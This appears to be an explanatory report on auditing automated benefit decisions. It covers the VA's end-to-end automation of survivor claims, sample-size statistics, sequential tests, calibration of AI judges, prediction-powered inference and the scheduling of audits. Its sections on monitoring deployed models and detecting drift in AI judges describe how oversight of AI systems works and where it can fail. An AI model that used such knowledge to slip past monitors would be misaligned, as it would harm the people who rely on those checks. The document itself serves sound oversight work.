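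An analyst had reported that defect years earlier, in April 2020, writing in the agency's tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The office in charge closed the report that month without acting, on the grounds that the letter would list the application and the decision would list the certificate. Staff told the inspectors that they began phasing in the automation in May 2020, although the agency said in its written comments that this began in November 2019. Either way, the agency knew of the defect at about the time of launch, and its later checks did not cover it.

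The Veterans Benefits Administration, which runs the system, disputes part of the review. It says its automated decisions meet all legal requirements because the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and allows them to appear in the letter instead of the decision. This is a fair reading of where the findings may go, but the inspectors reported that 145 letters did not contain them either. Staff who handle survivor benefits had also agreed with the inspectors, in May 2025, about the missing findings.

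The agency also complained that the inspectors had not shown why claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had never concluded that these claims were more prone to error. They had sampled more of them to test an early suspicion and then weighted the results, which is a normal way to study a small group.

The agency agreed to revise the checklist for automation but insisted that it would never match the one for staff, because the staff checklist is meant to catch "human variance," which the agency said doesn't exist in rule-based automation. If software writes every letter from one template, reviewers can check fewer letters, because a paragraph won't be missing from only some of them. But somebody still has to check the template against all the legal requirements at least once.

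In March 2025, after the inspectors presented their early results, the VA dropped the rule that decisions on survivor benefits needed a full written explanation, so lacking a full explanation no longer counted as a defect. Staff had often ignored the rule in claims they decided themselves. The inspectors accept that a short explanation is often enough, but they say the software can't recognise a case that needs a longer one. To address the other defects, the agency promised changes to its letters and summaries on a new platform by the end of October 2026.

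What Congress knew was also in dispute. One of the PACT Act's principles for automation was that it "should not be end-to-end", but the VA's modernisation plan did not disclose that software was granting survivor claims from beginning to end. The department's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirational, not binding. They may be right, but their advice doesn't explain why the plan left the practice out.

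### The VA's accuracy figure

The VA publishes an accuracy rate for ordinary disability claims, which staff decide with help from software. The 12-month rate rose from 91.6% in 2024 to 93.5% in 2025, according to CCK Law. Devlin told Congress in April 2026 that it had reached 93.95%, and MeriTalk reports 94.02%, which the VA called its best in two years. In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) cited VA employees who said that an automated tool for speeding up claim reviews makes mistakes that can cause errors and delay or deny benefits.

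The VA's figure is issue-based, so a claim for a bad knee, hearing loss and back pain counts as three issues. Human reviewers re-examine a sample of claims and judge whether staff decided each issue correctly, which makes the figure more informative than a grant rate. The VA also calculates how often staff handled a whole claim correctly. The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, reported in May 2026 that this rate was 84%, while the issue-based figure for the same three months was about 94%.

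The two rates are consistent. If staff decide each issue correctly 94% of the time and errors are independent, they will get every issue right in 83% of three-issue claims (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). Devlin and a colleague told the House committee that the issue-based rate is the VA's main internal measure because it gives more detail about errors. That makes sense for training staff, but a veteran is more likely to care whether the whole claim was right.

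The employees in Hogan's article describe the tool's mistakes, whereas the VA's rate measures decisions after staff have had a chance to correct those mistakes. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that software that summarises evidence made him faster, but that he often had to find what it had missed or fix an error. If raters catch most such mistakes, the tool can be unreliable while the final decisions improve. Staff accounts are good evidence that a kind of mistake happens, but they can't establish how often it reaches a final decision.

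Whether errors have soared also depends on whether one measures their number or their rate. The share of issues decided wrongly fell from 8.4% in 2024 to 6.5% in 2025. If the VA decided over 29% more issues in 2025, it made more errors despite being more accurate. The same applies to appeals. Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, reports that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which a veteran asks for a second look at a decision, has doubled since January 2025. Devlin says the share of decisions veterans dispute has stayed at 11 to 13%. At a constant rate, more decisions produce more disputes, and the number pending also depends on how fast staff resolve them.

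None of this makes the VA's figure a sound estimate of its accuracy. The VA's own employees do the checking, and an older VA OIG review found that they had missed a significant number of errors. They check three to five random claims from each rater every month, so they see a smaller share of the work of raters who decide more claims. Task & Purpose describes an employee in Philadelphia who approved claims in bulk and whose quality reviews covered less than 1% of the work. Devlin told the committee that, after a misconduct case, the VA began to flag unusually high output for extra review. This is a sensible use of outcome monitoring, because reviewers can use the number of claims a person completes to decide which files to open.

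A national rate can also hide a type of claim that staff often get wrong. Barrett (2026), in *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment*, reports that the VA made at least one error in each of 17,900 cases between June 2024 and May 2025. Those cases involved one narrow kind of disability and equal only about 0.6% of the 3 million claims that the VA completed in fiscal 2025. Another inspection found errors in an estimated 34% of cases in which the VA decided to reduce a veteran's benefits, according to What Veterans Think's *VA Disability Reduction Errors Found in 34% of Cases* (2026). Veterans must get notice and 60 days to send evidence before a reduction, and VA OIG (2026) found that staff did not always follow these rules. Inspectors tend to pick areas where they expect trouble, so the 34% figure should not be taken as the error rate for all claims.

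Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, compared the VA's internal reviews to police officers investigating themselves. He told The War Horse that it would be better to count the appeals that succeed or are sent back for another look. Appeals are more independent of the VA's claims staff, but counting them would replace a random sample with a self-selected one. An outside body that re-decided a random sample of claims would avoid both problems.

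The published figures are better evidence of how accuracy has changed than of how high it is. If reviewers miss errors at a steady rate, accuracy probably improved after 2024, though the true rate is lower than 94%. Even 94% is below the VA's target of 98% and the roughly 97% it reported in early 2022. Automation may have contributed little to the improvement. The VA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and some observers blame the earlier decline on their inexperience, so accuracy could have risen as they learned the job. To find out whether the software helps, the VA could randomly assign similar claims to raters with and without it, then have other reviewers decide a sample from each group again without knowing which raters used it.

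## Estimating errors from a random sample of cases

A sample audit can reveal errors that leave every total unchanged, because people decide the sampled claims again. The number of claims they must review depends on whether the agency wants to find one example of a fault, estimate the error rate, or detect an increase in it. The hypothetical agency's 100 reviews a month will usually turn up an example, but they give only a rough estimate of the error rate and will often fail to reveal an increase.

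### The chance of drawing one example

If a fault affects a share *f* of all claims, a random sample of *n* claims includes at least one affected claim with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

After the update, 2% of the agency's claims are new wrongful denials, so a random sample of 100 claims a month has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the agency needs to review roughly 3/*f* claims, where *f* is the fraction of claims affected. The table applies this to the update, to the smaller fault that affected 20 fishing-crew claims a month, and to a fault half that size.

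| New wrongful denials a month | Chance of drawing one in 100 reviews | Reviews for a 95% chance | Wrongful denials by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 87% | 149 | about 300 |
| 20 (0.2%) | 18% | 1,497 | about 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 10% | 2,995 | about 300 |

The last column stays the same because the agency reviews 1% of its claims whatever the fault. A rare fault takes longer to detect (30 months in the bottom row), but it harms fewer people each month. To halve the 300, the agency would have to review 2% of its claims.

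Drawing a sample isn't enough. In an average month after the update, it contains five wrong decisions instead of three, and auditors who only correct them may not notice that two have the same cause.

### Estimating the rate and noticing a rise

The share of wrong decisions in a random sample estimates the error rate. Its standard error follows the formula already used for the grant rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), with the error rate as *p*. With a true rate of 5% and 100 reviews, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. An agency that finds five errors in 100 reviews can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. To get within one percentage point of the true rate 95% of the time, it would need about 1,800 reviews, or a year and a half of audits.

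To notice a rise, the agency has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it will accept missing a real change. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, uses a normal approximation to derive the sample size. For a one-sided test of whether the rate has gone from *p₀* to *p₁*, the formula is

*n* = [*z₁*√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + *z₂*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₀*)².

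Here *z₁* is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and *z₂* is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. To detect a rise from 3% to 5%, the agency would need about 540 reviews. Collecting them would take more than five months, and by then the system would have wrongly denied about 1,080 people. A single month's audit would detect the rise under the same test only 23% of the time, although it has an 87% chance of containing at least one of the new errors.

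Even 540 reviews would be enough only if the agency knew that the old rate was exactly 3%. If it has to estimate the old rate by sampling too, it needs about 1,190 reviews from before the update and as many from after it. The agency could detect this update much sooner by monitoring the grant rate, so the audit is more useful for faults that don't change the grant rate.

### Dividing the sample into groups

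In a stratified sample, auditors divide the claims into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each. They then weight each group's error rate by its share of the caseload. After the update, 8.75% of the invented agency's denials are wrong and 2.5% of its grants, so the overall rate is

0.4 × 8.75% + 0.6 × 2.5% = 5%.

Auditors can read extra denials, where the update's errors are, and still estimate the overall error rate by weighting denials and grants according to their shares of all decisions. In a sample of 80 denials and 20 grants, about 7.5% of the decisions will be wrong, and weighting brings the estimate back to 5%. The inspectors who reviewed the VA's survivor benefits weighted their two samples for the same reason.

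| Denials and grants reviewed | Chance of drawing an error from the update | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 87% | 2.2 points |
| 50 and 50 | 92% | 2.1 points |
| 80 and 20 | 98% | 2.4 points |
| 90 and 10 | 99% | 3.2 points |

Oversampling denials does little harm to the estimate unless the sample contains very few grants. With 10 grants, each one represents 600, so a single wrongful grant adds six points to the estimated error rate. The 80–20 split looks like a good choice for this agency because it almost always finds an example and makes the estimate only slightly worse.

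A sample that leaves out the group that seems safe can miss many errors. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a language model labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not. Its false-positive rate was below 1%, so a check of the postings it had flagged as remote would have made it look very accurate. But it had missed 55% of the remote jobs. Those errors were scattered through the much larger unflagged group, where a single reviewed posting could represent 300. An agency that reads only the claims its software marks as suspicious would likewise miss the errors among the claims it didn't mark.

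Confidence scores offer another way to divide claims. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using language models that answered multiple-choice questions, not benefit claims. Each model reported its confidence in each answer. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could simulate an audit 5,000 times and compare every estimate with the true value.

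Most of the models were overconfident, one by almost 60 percentage points on average. This didn't bias the estimates, because the researchers used the scores only to sort answers into groups and did not treat a score of 90% as a 90% chance of being right.

The estimate's error depended heavily on how the human reviews were divided among the confidence groups. In the main example, GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of 8,000 questions correctly. With 200 human labels, the estimate's typical error was 4.56 points if every group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 points if each received labels in proportion to its size. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not using confidence at all. Most answers fell into a few large groups, and equal allocation put too many labels in the small ones.

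Neyman allocation, the best possible split, gives more reviews to groups that are large or have an error rate near 50%. It requires error rates that nobody knows before the audit, though an agency could estimate them with a small pilot sample from each group. In the simulation, it reached 2.41 points, barely better than proportional allocation, which is simpler and seems good enough here.

Stratifying by confidence also avoids the selective-labels problem, because an audit that draws from every confidence group can still find the update's high-confidence errors.

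### Checking after every case

The test with 540 reviews works only if staff wait for all 540 results. Waiting is hard to defend if the first 100 look bad, but testing again after every case adds more chances of a false alarm, and the 5% limit covers only one test. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeatedly applied a standard 5% test to streams of data in which nothing had changed, and the test gave a false alarm in 75% of them.

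Sequential tests remain valid however often staff check the results. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) explains them through an imaginary sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against the system before seeing each audit result. If the system is sound, the bets are fair, and a mathematical result called Ville's inequality shows that the sceptic has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Staff can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the sceptic has $20, and the risk of a false alarm stays within that limit however long the test runs.

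At the invented agency, the sceptic could bet that the error rate is 5% rather than 3%. Each wrong decision multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 0.05/0.03, or about 1.67. Each correct one multiplies it by 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 3%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the sceptic should expect no gain.

If the error rate is 5%, the wealth reaches $20 after about 550 claims on average, so the sequential test is no faster than the fixed test at finding the fault the fixed test was designed for. It is faster when the fault is worse than expected. If the error rate had jumped to 10%, the same bets would reach $20 after about 100 claims, or one month, without staff having to guess the size of the fault correctly in advance.

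In this calculation, the sceptic starts betting on the day of the update. If the sceptic had made the same bets for a year beforehand, 1,200 audits at the old error rate would typically have reduced the $1 to about a third of a cent. Winning that back would take about 1,000 more claims. Chugg and colleagues let the size of each bet depend on earlier results, which keeps losses small while nothing is wrong. An agency could also restart the test periodically, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

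Chugg and colleagues designed their test to detect unequal treatment of two groups. On credit, census and health insurance data, it kept false alarms within the limit and usually found the unfairness sooner than conventional tests corrected for repeated looks. It can also use data collected for another purpose if the auditor knows how likely each case was to be selected, but it then takes longer to reach a result.

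A gap in overall grant rates may reflect only a different mix of claims, so the auditor can instead compare grant rates among people who were entitled to benefits. Someone must first establish who was entitled.

An agency may want to run the test separately for each office or type of claim. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of combining the results. The standard method gives each type its own sceptic and multiplies the amount a sceptic must reach to win by the number of types. With 20 types, that amount rises from $20 to $400. Because wealth grows by multiplication, reaching $400 takes only about twice as much evidence as reaching $20.

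This works well if the fault affects one or two types. If it affects most of them, multiplying the sceptics' wealth gives a faster result, and Bharti and colleagues propose a combined test that does reasonably well in both situations. Testing the types separately is better than ignoring them. In one of Li's experiments, a test on the pooled data never detected a mild fault confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic could. But a small audit may have too few reviews of each type, since 100 reviews spread over 20 types leave only five for each.

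### Audits weighted by money

A financial auditor usually cares about how much money is wrong, not how many transactions are. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, adapt a method from election auditing to this purpose. The auditor chooses a margin, such as five percentage points, and a confidence level, such as 95%. The audit then goes as follows:

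1. Draw a transaction at random, with larger ones more likely to come up in proportion to their value.
2. Establish its true value by hand.
3. Recalculate the range of plausible answers for the share of all money that is misstated.
4. Stop once the range is narrower than the margin. Otherwise draw another transaction.

The range stays valid at every step for the same reason the sceptic's bets do. It also narrows because unchecked transactions can't be wrong by more than their total value. In the simulations, an auditor who drew every transaction with equal probability and ignored this limit had to check all of them to reach a five-point margin. Drawing by value required far fewer checks.

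The method can also use an AI's guesses about which transactions are wrong. The audit finishes sooner if the guesses track the true errors, and the method stops relying on them if they don't. The guarantee holds in either case.

An audit that draws benefit claims in proportion to the amount paid would never select a denial, because claims the system refused have a payment of zero. A benefits agency could instead use the amount each person would have received if granted, or audit denials separately. States audit denials separately for food assistance. The US Department of Agriculture describes monthly samples of recipients and separate samples of households whose benefits the state denied, suspended or ended.

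### AI judges and their correction

A second model, which researchers call an AI judge, can check the first model's decisions much more cheaply than a person can. Suppose the invented agency uses a judge to check all 10,000 claims each month, and the judge flags 80% of the wrong decisions but also 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 7.25% of claims before the update and 8.75% after. Both figures are far above the true error rates of 3% and 5%, because most decisions are correct and the judge flags some of those by mistake.

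*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. If the judge flags a share *q* of all claims, a share *s* of the wrong decisions and a share *b* of the correct ones, the true error rate is

*e* = (*q* − *b*) / (*s* − *b*).

After the update, that gives (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 5%, which is correct. But people have to decide some claims to measure *s* and *b*, and small mistakes in these figures have large effects. If staff put *b* at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate drops to 3.7%. They would have to check about 475 correct decisions to reduce the typical error in *b* to one percentage point.

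Choi and colleagues worked out when calibrating an AI judge takes fewer human labels than auditing a random sample directly, at the same precision. By their formula, calibrating the invented agency's judge would take almost twice as many labels as a direct audit. If the judge flagged only 1% of correct decisions, calibration would take fewer than half as many labels as the audit. These figures assume unlimited free AI judgments and a ready supply of wrong decisions to test the judge on. Without that supply, staff would have to read about 1,000 claims to find 50 wrong ones at a 5% error rate.

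In the experiments, eight models judged one another's answers, making 56 pairs of judge and answering model. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in 6 of the 56 pairs on a benchmark of text questions, and in none on a harder benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. Most of GPT-5.5's answers are correct, so a judge can reach high accuracy by accepting nearly all of them.

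The cost of running the judges mattered less. In the six successful pairs, the judge saved money if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from 9 cents to about $22. Deciding a disputed benefit claim afresh would probably cost more than $22. But multiple-choice questions are a poor stand-in for benefit claims, and stronger models may make better judges.

### Prediction-powered inference

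The count of 6 in 56 also depends on the method of correction. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human audit and uses the AI judge only to adjust it. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give the formula

estimate = *H* + *w* × (*A* − *a*).

*H* is the error rate that people found in the sample, *A* is the share of all claims that the judge flags, *a* is the share it flags in the sample, and *w* is a weight. In the original method, *w* is 1.

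Suppose auditors find 4 errors in their 100 claims, and the judge flags 7% of those claims but 8.75% of the whole caseload. The sample seems to have contained fewer doubtful claims than usual, so PPI adds the 1.75-point difference to the auditors' 4%, giving an estimate of 5.75%. The judge's mistakes cancel out on average because they affect both of its rates equally.

The judge's errors cancel out on average, but the standard error with this judge would be about 2.4 points, worse than the 2.2 points from human reviews alone. A refinement called PPI++ sets the judge's weight according to how closely it agrees with people. Here the best weight is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 4.8% and cuts the standard error to 1.8 points. The 100 human reviews are then as informative as about 150 would be on their own.

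But the agency has to estimate the weight from the same small set of human labels, and Mani and colleagues show that this can cancel the benefit. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the judge and people is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. The judge in the example reaches 0.58, but a typical sample of 100 claims contains only five errors, so its estimate of the correlation is less reliable than the bell-curve rule suggests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that reports a corrected figure only with at least 15 human labels. A benefits audit should use many more, because 15 claims will often contain no errors.

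Staff should also recalibrate a judge after an update to the system it evaluates, because the judge may handle the new errors differently from the old ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions using judges that could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones. When the correction reused one model's calibration for the other, it ranked the worse model first with high confidence. An agency that keeps its old calibration after an update is likewise applying one model's calibration to another.

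The judge can change too, if its vendor releases a new version. Li's remedy is to have the judge regularly re-mark a fixed set of cases that people have already decided. A change in the system that decides claims can't affect those old cases, so if the judge's marks on them shift, the judge has changed. In tests, this method detected an unannounced change of judge in all 60 runs. When the judge was given stricter scoring instructions, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and missed the cause in the other 10. A benefits agency would have to replace its fixed cases whenever the rules changed.

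PPI also works with sequential tests. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a monitor that staff can check continuously and that is designed to raise an alarm only when changes in the cases make the model noticeably worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add an AI judge to the monitor so it needs fewer human labels to raise an alarm. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the judge is.

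That monitor tracks the average error rate since it was switched on, so it can be slow to detect a rise. Suppose the invented agency sets it to raise an alarm when the average passes 4%, and the update arrives after a year at 3%. If the error rate then rises to 5%, the average will take another year to reach 4%, even with perfect data. The agency would do better to start a new average with each update.

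### When the reviewers are wrong

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth, but reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the auditors catch 80% of wrong decisions and object to 2% of correct ones. If the true error rate was 3% before the update and 5% after it, they would report 4.3% and 5.9%, overstating both rates and understating the increase. Reviewing more cases wouldn't reduce this bias.

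Choi and colleagues show that the correction for AI judges' errors also works for human reviewers. With the figures above, the estimated error rate is (5.9% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 5%. To use this correction, the agency must know how often its reviewers are wrong, which it can't learn from one label per claim.

It could have two people decide each claim independently and send their disagreements to an expert. If the expert is always right, a wrong decision goes undetected only when both reviewers miss it, which happens 4% of the time. The estimates become 2.9% and 4.8%, close to the true values. This doubles the ordinary reviewing work but sends only about 5 of every 100 claims to the expert.

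The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both follow the same faulty instruction, as staff did in the VA's hypertension project, they will agree on the wrong answer and the expert won't see the claim. The expert should therefore also check some claims on which the reviewers agree.

Food assistance uses a cheaper form of repeated review, in which federal reviewers recheck some of the cases in each state's sample. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that a regression combines both sets of findings into the official error rate. This closely resembles PPI++, with the state's review serving as the AI judge's label and the federal review as the trusted label. Mani and colleagues point out that survey statisticians used the same estimators long before they were called PPI. Federal regulations in the eCFR also require a check on each state's reported error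 rate for denials.

The second review did not remove all the bias. *FNS Quality Control Process*, an audit by the department's inspector general, found that states had used consultants and error review committees to reduce the number of errors their reviewers reported, which made the official rate too low. It also found federal oversight inadequate. A correction for honest mistakes assumes that reviewers err at a steady rate, but they don't when they look hardest for reasons to excuse errors.

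The information reviewers see also affects their judgment. In Farahat's study, a person's labels for job postings followed salary about three times as closely when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, though the evidence for this difference was not conclusive. Auditors should decide a claim before they see the system's decision. If they see its decision first and catch only 31% of its mistakes, as the online workers did with errors that required knowledge of the rules, the chance of catching at least one of the update's errors in 100 reviews falls from 87% to 46%.

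### Finding what the errors have in common

Once auditors have a set of confirmed errors, they can look for a shared cause. Suppose the update makes the system misread one entry on a form. The entry appears on 250 claims a month, and the system wrongly denies 200 of them. The first month's audit finds five errors, two of them on claims with that entry, although it appears on only 2.5% of all claims.

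The chance that at least two of five unrelated errors would share this particular entry is about 0.6%. But if staff compare the errors on 200 features, each as rare as this one, they should expect about one such coincidence even if nothing is wrong. After a second month, four of about ten errors will have the entry. Chance alone would produce a match that large in fewer than one in 70 such searches.

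Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, turn this reasoning into a procedure called JANUS. The auditor first lists the features to test, without looking at the errors, and splits the sample in two. In one half, the auditor compares the error rate of cases that have each feature with the rate of those that don't, then shuffles the features at random among the cases to see how large a difference chance can produce. If the difference for a feature clearly exceeds this, the auditor tests that feature in the other half, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

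One test used 160 questions in which a language model had to find a code in a set of linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when it had to follow a long chain of tables and 7.5% wrong otherwise. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, but four of those five were variations on the same problem, so the number of confirmed patterns can overstate the number of separate causes.

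JANUS found no pattern in the errors on two public benchmarks, but those errors may not have been random. With samples of 115 to 160 questions, it had an 80% chance of confirming a pattern only if the two error rates differed by at least 36 percentage points, and it almost never confirmed differences of 5 to 15 points. Standard statistical tests combined with the same second check found the same patterns as JANUS, and one of them reported fewer false patterns. The second check matters most, and an agency can do it without special software.

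The form entry would be easy to confirm as the cause because the error rate is more than 80% with it and about 3% without it. Staff can check before the second month's audit by pulling 20 more claims with that entry and deciding them again. If the entry is a coincidence, they should find about one error or none. If the update is misreading it, they should find about 16, and the agency can then search its records for everyone else whose claim had the same entry, including people who never appealed.

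## How often to audit

Staff can look for the common cause of a set of errors only after an audit finds them, and until then the fault behind them keeps harming people. More frequent audits limit that harm but take more staff time. Engineers have studied the same trade-off since the 1950s, in factories and in machines whose failures show up only on inspection.

### Audit costs and the harm from waiting

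In the classic inspection model, a machine fails at a random time and nobody notices until the next inspection. Each inspection costs money, and so does every hour of unnoticed failure. The best schedule has the lowest expected total cost. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) credits this model to Barlow, Hunter and Proschan. *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) describes a parallel approach to factory quality control, with sources going back to 1956.

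For an agency, let *c* be the cost of one audit, *T* the audit interval in months, *λ* the average number of faults that begin each month, *h* the harm one fault does each month, and *p* the chance that an audit finds an existing fault. The average monthly cost then follows in four steps:

1. Audits cost *c*/*T* a month.
2. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two audits, so the next audit comes *T*/2 months later on average. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same result for periodic inspections.
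3. Finding the fault takes 1/*p* audits on average. Each audit after the first adds another *T* months, so the average detection delay is *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1), or *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).
4. If faults are rare enough not to overlap, the harm from undetected faults averages *λhT*(1/*p* − 1/2) a month.

The total is

*c*/*T* + *λhT*(1/*p* − 1/2).

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

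*T* = √(*c* / [*λh*(1/*p* − 1/2)]).

Kaio and Osaki derive a more general rule for inspections that can miss a failure. Their rule reduces to this formula when the fault rate is constant.

Suppose the invented agency spends $200 to decide a claim afresh, so its audit of 100 claims costs $20,000. Suppose also that a fault like the one in the update begins once every 24 months on average and causes 200 wrongful denials a month. At $500 of harm per denial, that is $100,000 of harm a month. If an audit always finds an existing fault, the best interval between audits is about 3.1 months. If it finds one only half the time, the best interval is 1.8 months, because a fault may go undetected through several audits.

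The agency's actual chance depends on what counts as finding the fault. Its sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including one of the update's errors, which gives an interval of 2.7 months. If staff act only when a statistical test shows that the error rate has risen, the chance is 23% and the interval drops to 1.1 months. (The formula treats every audit as a fresh attempt, so staff who pool the results of several audits will do better than this.)

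Based on the 87% figure, the agency's monthly audits are more frequent than necessary. But $500 is a low estimate of the harm from a wrongful denial. If each one did about $3,700 of harm, monthly audits would be best, and someone who wrongly loses a few months of unemployment benefits can easily lose that much.

Nobody knows the fault rate or the harm precisely, but moderate errors in estimating them add little to the total cost. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises that cost by only 25%. Because of the square root, the estimated fault rate would have to be four times too high or too low to produce such an interval. In Kaio and Osaki's example, schedules from three simpler methods cost less than half a percent more than the exact optimum. J. B. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) derives a schedule that an agency with no idea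 of the fault rate can use to minimize its worst-case cost.

The approximation works well only when the interval between audits is short compared with the time between faults. Deeb and Hryniewicz attach the same condition to their approximation. The error is small here, since an exact calculation for an audit that never misses a fault gives 3.2 months instead of 3.1. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that can miss a fault and take time to carry out.

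Repair time adds the same harm however often the agency audits, so it doesn't affect the best interval between audits. That interval does depend on how else faults are found, so the audit schedule should be based mainly on the faults that are unlikely to show up in totals or appeals.

### Many small audits or a few large ones

An agency that can review 1,200 decisions a year can do so in one large audit or several smaller ones. The table applies if one example is enough to expose the update's fault and each audit samples recent decisions.

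| Schedule | Chance that one audit draws an error from the update | Average detection delay | Wrongful denials by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 claims, four times a month | 40% | 0.5 months | about 100 |
| 100 claims a month | 87% | 0.65 months | about 130 |
| 300 claims a quarter | over 99% | 1.5 months | about 300 |
| 1,200 claims a year | over 99% | 6 months | about 1,200 |

Each small weekly audit usually misses the fault, but weekly audits still find it soonest on average because another follows a week later. They find it only slightly sooner than monthly audits, though, and every audit requires some fixed work, such as drawing the sample and writing up the results.

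A formal audit can involve a lot of this fixed work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses audits in which a company checks its own safety controls, which is broader than deciding claims again. Preparation, fieldwork and reporting often take several weeks and require time from both the auditors and the people they audit. Companies across industries usually audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Quarterly audits are uncommon even in high-risk industries, partly because repeated requests for interviews and documents wear staff out.

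An agency could run the two kinds of audit on separate schedules, checking a small random sample of claims every week or month and reviewing training, guidance and contracts once a year. Staff can check the samples with little preparation once they have a routine.

### When the deployer bears only part of the harm

The 3.1-month interval is based on all the harm, whoever suffers it. A deployer that considers only its own costs will count the full cost of the audit but only a share, *s*, of the harm. Replacing *h* with *sh* in the formula makes its preferred interval longer by a factor of 1/√*s*. The table again assumes that an audit always finds an existing fault.

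| Share of harm the deployer bears | Interval it prefers | Monthly cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1 months | $12,900 |
| 50% | 4.4 months | $13,700 |
| 25% | 6.2 months | $16,100 |
| 10% | 9.8 months | $22,500 |

A deployer that bears 10% of the harm saves about $3,000 a month by waiting 9.8 months between audits instead of 3.1, while everyone else loses an extra $12,600. The average fault wrongly denies about 980 people before an audit finds it, up from 310. The exact calculation gives an even longer wait of about 11.5 months. The losses are small unless the deployer's share is low. A deployer that bears half the harm audits often enough to keep the total cost within about 6% of the minimum.

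In practice the share can be very low. In the earlier example, appeals made the agency pay only 8% of the people the update wrongly denied, and it already owed them that money. An agency that cared only about its budget would gain from the fault, and the formula would give it no reason to audit denials. Most agencies also have motives that don't show up in the budget, including professional pride, the law and fear of a scandal.

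For wrongful grants, the payer's share is much closer to 100%, so a payer that follows its own interest will check grants more often than denials.

### How audit evidence goes out of date

Audits cover past decisions. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, works out how much such evidence can support in payment fraud, where a model scores every transaction and software approves those with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst. The firm sets a limit on the error rate and lets the software act alone on a range of scores only if audits support doing so.

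Deng first proves that old audits can't establish today's error rate by themselves. Two firms could have identical records up to this morning, yet today one firm's software approves only legitimate transactions and the other's approves only fraudulent ones. Any calculation based on those records would give both firms the same answer, which would be badly wrong for at least one of them. To draw any conclusion about today's error rate from old audits, a firm has to assume some limit on how fast the rate can change.

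Deng's method makes that assumption explicit. It takes an upper bound on the error rate from past audits and adds the assumed maximum rate of change multiplied by the average age of the audits. If the total is within the firm's limit, the software may act alone. Otherwise, the cases go to analysts.

The invented agency could use the same reasoning before the update. Suppose it wants to show that its error rate is below 5%, assumes the rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a month, and has always found 3% of decisions wrong in its audits. It has to decide how many months of audits to count.

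| Audits counted | 95% upper bound from the sample | Allowance for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 months (300 claims) | 5.2% | 0.15 points | 5.3% |
| Last 6 months (600 claims) | 4.4% | 0.3 points | 4.7% |
| Last 12 months (1,200 claims) | 3.9% | 0.6 points | 4.5% |
| Last 24 months (2,400 claims) | 3.6% | 1.2 points | 4.8% |
| Last 36 months (3,600 claims) | 3.5% | 1.8 points | 5.3% |

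A year of audits works best here, because three months provides too few audits and three years includes audits that are too old. The agency has to choose the period before it looks at the errors, or it could pick the one that makes it look best. Deng's own bounds are stricter because they also cover repeated tests of many score ranges.

The allowance uses up the limit quickly. On a public dataset of online payments with a 2% limit, the software could handle 84% of transactions if the firm assumed no change. An assumed rise of 0.02 percentage points a day cut this to 53%, and 0.05 points a day cut it to 5%.

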